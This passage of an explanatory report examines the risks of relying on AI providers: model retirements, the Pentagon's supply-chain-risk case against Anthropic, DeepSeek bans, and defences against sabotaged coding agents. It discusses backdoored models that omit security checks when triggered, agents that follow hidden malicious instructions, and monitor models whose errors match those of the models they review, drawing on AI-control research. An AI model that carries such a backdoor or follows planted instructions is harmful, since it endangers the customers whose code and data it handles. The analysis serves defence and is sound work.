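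Like OpenAI, Anthropic has done this. It restricted the coding tool Windsurf's access to Claude in June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf, and revoked OpenAI's own access two months later, according to AI Central's *Access Revoked*. In disputes like these, the coding tool's ordinary customers have no contract with the provider that withdraws and no say in the outcome.

Far more often, a provider retires a model. OpenAI gave six months' notice that GPT-5 and o3 would become unavailable through its programming interface on 11 December 2026. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) explains that customers' fine-tuned versions would stop working the same day and that software still requesting a retired model would get an error. Customers who move from GPT-5 mini to the model OpenAI recommends will pay $1 instead of $0.25 per million tokens they send,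 and $5 instead of $2 per million they receive. Six months is a reasonable time to rewrite software, but short for a customer that may need the old model as evidence.

### The Defense Department's case against Anthropic

The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, has gone further than any other customer in excluding an American AI provider. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024 and a special version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. It had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance after eighteen months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

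That autumn the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, because it did not think the model was safe for either. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said he would otherwise label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply the model without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

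Both laws concern the danger that somebody will tamper with technology the government buys, so the courts had to consider whether Anthropic could alter or disable Claude. The department's four-page justification relied on the claim that the company had backdoor access to its models after deployment. Anthropic replied that it had no such access to Claude Gov. Its restrictions on the department were contractual promises that it had no technical means of enforcing, and it couldn't directly see how the department used the model. Claude Gov recorded risk scores for users' requests, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores, and the system that recorded them couldn't change the model's behaviour.

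By August, government lawyers had largely abandoned the claim about backdoor access. Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks" such access, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. The government still argued that it couldn't trust Anthropic to protect the integrity of its models, and cited the company's hostility in the press.

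The government had a better argument about what Anthropic does before delivery. The company trains Claude to refuse some tasks and says this can prevent behavior it doesn't want. The department feared that Anthropic might build in refusals that interfered with work the department considered lawful and necessary. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) objects to the uncertainty military users face when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. An army can reasonably worry about this even if nobody can change the model once it is installed.

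The two laws led the courts to opposite results.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, malicious additions, or "otherwise subvert" | Sabotage, malicious additions, data theft, or "otherwise manipulate" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
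| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August | Designation upheld by two judges to one, 25 September |

Judge Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. She noted that Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security days before he called it a danger, and that the department kept negotiating afterwards. She also thought the government's discussions about collaborating on Mythos were inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage.

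In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that training restrictions into a model counts as manipulating it, and that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority did not dispute Judge Lin's reading of the other law, but it rejected the First Amendment retaliation claim. It found that the department had acted because of the contract dispute, since the department had tolerated the company's public advocacy for years. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, like the words around it, and that the majority's reading would let officials label as a supply chain risk any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions they disliked.

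The September ruling lets the department keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for it. The ban doesn't bind other federal agencies. Anthropic said it was considering further review. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) warns that contractors may struggle to tell how far the ban reaches, for example when a company-wide accounting tool includes Claude. If the fictional company sold software to the military, it might have to give up a Claude-based agent even if the agent had never made a mistake.

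Neither court found that Anthropic had sabotaged anything, and on the appeals court's reading, the government can label a supplier a risk without suspecting bad intentions. By the same reasoning, a supplier that can cut off customers who don't pay, or send out software updates, might qualify. Other customers can therefore learn little from the label about whether somebody has tampered with a model.

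An ordinary customer is also more exposed to its provider than the department was. Anthropic could not alter or switch off the Claude Gov models the department was using, but it runs the commercial service itself and disabled Fable 5 for everyone within hours of an order.

### The evidence behind bans on DeepSeek

Several governments had already excluded the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Early in 2025, Australia, Taiwan, Texas and several other American states barred its products from government devices. Italy's privacy regulator ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. In December 2025 Congress told the Defense Department to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems.

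Most of the evidence concerned privacy. DeepSeek said in its policy that it stored users' data in China, where the law requires companies to help the intelligence services. The security firm Wiz found that a DeepSeek database containing chat histories was open to the internet. South Korea's privacy regulator suspended new downloads of the app in February 2025 and found that DeepSeek had sent users' requests to a company affiliated with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The regulator let downloads resume that April after DeepSeek made changes.

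These are good reasons to keep confidential work out of DeepSeek's app, but they don't show that anyone sabotaged the model. A customer can avoid the privacy problem by running DeepSeek's published weights on its own machines, but that wouldn't remove any sabotage trained into the model.

The US government's testing centre, CAISI, tested the model itself and reported in autumn 2025 that agents built on one DeepSeek model were on average twelve times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working with. The US government wants American companies to win, so CAISI's choice of comparisons deserves some scrutiny, but weak resistance to such attacks is a hazard whatever its cause.

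An experiment CrowdStrike published in November 2025 is much closer to the fictional company's problem. Its researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 to write software and found serious security flaws in 19% of the results. The figure rose to 27.2% when they said the software was for an industrial control system in Tibet. They suggested that the increase was an unintended side effect of training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line, and they had no evidence that anybody had ordered it.

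One would expect a backdoor to produce this pattern, but a victim could hardly prove anything with it. By the formula (s − b)/s, the chance that the mention of Tibet caused any particular flaw is 8.2 ÷ 27.2, or about 30%. A government can still act on such evidence, because it can refuse a supplier without proving intent. The fictional company can do the same.

### Does splitting the work reduce the risk?

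Splitting work between providers is a sensible precaution against suspensions. A company with half its developers on Claude and half on a GPT model would have kept working through June. Splitting is less useful against sabotage. If each of two providers has a 1% chance of selling a sabotaged coding agent, a company using one provider has a 1% chance that sabotage affects all its new code, while a company splitting its work evenly between both has almost a 2% chance that sabotage affects at least half. The expected share of affected code is 1% either way, but attackers may need only one sabotaged page to get in, so splitting could make a break-in more likely.

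It helps more if the company has one provider's model check the work of the other's. Suppose two models review the same code and each misses 10% of flaws. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If the second model misses half of the flaws that the first one missed, both miss 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%, which is five times as many. In general,

share both miss = share the first misses × share of those the second also misses

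The same reasoning applies when one model writes and the other reviews. In the earlier example, a clean agent leaves out the security check on 20 of every 1,000 pages. A reviewer that catches 90% of these leaves two pages without the check. A reviewer that tends to overlook the same things as the writer, and catches only half, leaves ten. That reviewer is still worth having, but anyone who assumed the two models' mistakes were independent would expect it to catch far more.

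### How alike are different companies' mistakes?

Elliot Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using two public leaderboards and a job-application screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each picked at random among three wrong options, they would match a third of the time. Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, tended to make more similar mistakes. But larger and more accurate models made highly similar mistakes even when they came from different companies.

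This is discouraging, because the best models are the ones a customer would most want as reviewers. But the 60% figure can't be applied directly to the 5% example, because it measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, and a customer needs to know how often the second is wrong when the first is. Answering multiple-choice questions is also quite different from spotting a missing line of code.

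Shashwat Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Two accurate models often agree because both are right. After adjusting for this, they found that models' mistakes became more alike as their abilities improved. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them. A reviewer chosen because it usually agrees with the agent might therefore be a poor choice.

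In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities wrote 27 separate versions of the same program. The researchers ran each version on a million test cases, and several versions failed on the same cases much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. People who work separately can still have trouble with the same parts of a problem, and models trained on much of the same public code probably do too.

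Sabotage may be less correlated between providers than ordinary mistakes are. If an engineer at one company trains its agent to leave out a check when a certain customer's name appears, that training would not make another company's model ignore the gap. Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues tested a related arrangement in *AI Control* (2023). They had GPT-4 write programs with hidden flaws and used the weaker GPT-3.5, which they assumed was trustworthy, to decide which programs people should inspect. This worked considerably better than simpler precautions, although the researchers knew that the flaws were there.

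Using two providers may not protect a customer against poisoned public code, because both may have collected it. A model can also inherit behavior from another model whose output it was trained on. OpenAI's notice about Cursor says that Musk admitted under oath that xAI had used OpenAI's technology in a way that broke OpenAI's terms, and AI Central explains that xAI had generated training data with OpenAI's models. xAI's Grok would therefore be a less independent reviewer of a GPT model than the two brand names suggest. Providers rarely publish enough about their training data for a customer to measure the overlap.

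The company can measure the overlap in mistakes itself. It could plant 400 security flaws in copies of its own code and ask both models to find them. If each model missed 40 flaws, and 20 of them were the same, the second model would have caught only half of the flaws the first missed. The result would apply only to the kinds of flaw the company thought to plant, but it would be more relevant than a leaderboard.

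### What would have caught the missing check?

Most software companies already take several precautions. Some would have had a good chance of catching the gap in the password-reset page, while others would only have limited the damage or helped afterwards.

| Precaution | Would it have caught the missing check? | What else it offers |
|---|---|---|
| Staying on a fixed model version | No | Delays any later tampering |
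| Keeping logs | No | Shows which other code to inspect |
| Narrow permissions for the agent | No | Limits theft and direct damage |
| Review by another provider's model | Perhaps | Catches some ordinary bugs cheaply |
| Review by a security specialist | Probably | Also covers flaws the team has not met before |
| A test written by a person | Yes, if someone thought of this attack | Runs again after every later change |

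A fixed version protects the company only from changes made after it chose that version. If someone had already sabotaged the model, the company would keep using the sabotaged version.

Once somebody found the gap, the company could use its logs to find all the other pages the same model version wrote, if it had kept every request and answer with the date and version. It could also replay the original request with and without the company's name, but only until the provider retired that version. OpenAI scheduled the August 2025 version of GPT-5 for retirement after sixteen months. A company that spots a warning sign should therefore run such experiments at once and keep copies of its logs outside the provider's systems.

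Narrow permissions would not have helped, because the agent needed permission to edit the page it was writing. They would help a great deal if a sabotaged agent tried to copy passwords or send customers' data elsewhere, because an agent that writes code in a sealed workspace, without access to live systems, can't do either directly. The company could also limit the harm a bad page does after release. An alert for an unusual number of password resets might have exposed the attackers after dozens of stolen accounts instead of thousands, and fewer customers might have left.

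Reviewers get used to approving code that mostly works, and a missing line is harder to notice than a wrong one. A security specialist with a checklist would have had a better chance of noticing it, because the checklist would include items such as whether a reset link works only for the account that requested it.

A person could also have turned that question into an automatic test that requests a reset link for one account and tries to use it on another. The test would have failed on the day the agent wrote the page, whether the flaw came from an accident, a poisoned document or a dishonest engineer. Someone other than the agent would have to write the test, because a sabotaged agent might leave that check out of its own tests.

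Suppose the company makes 6,000 changes a year and 5% of them affect logins, payments or personal data. If a specialist spent two hours reviewing each of those 300 changes, the work would take 600 hours, about a third of one person's working year, and cost far less than a $20 million loss. But a saboteur who guessed this rule would put the flaws in the other 5,700 changes, and some of those, such as a change to a routine that formats web addresses, can also give attackers a way in.
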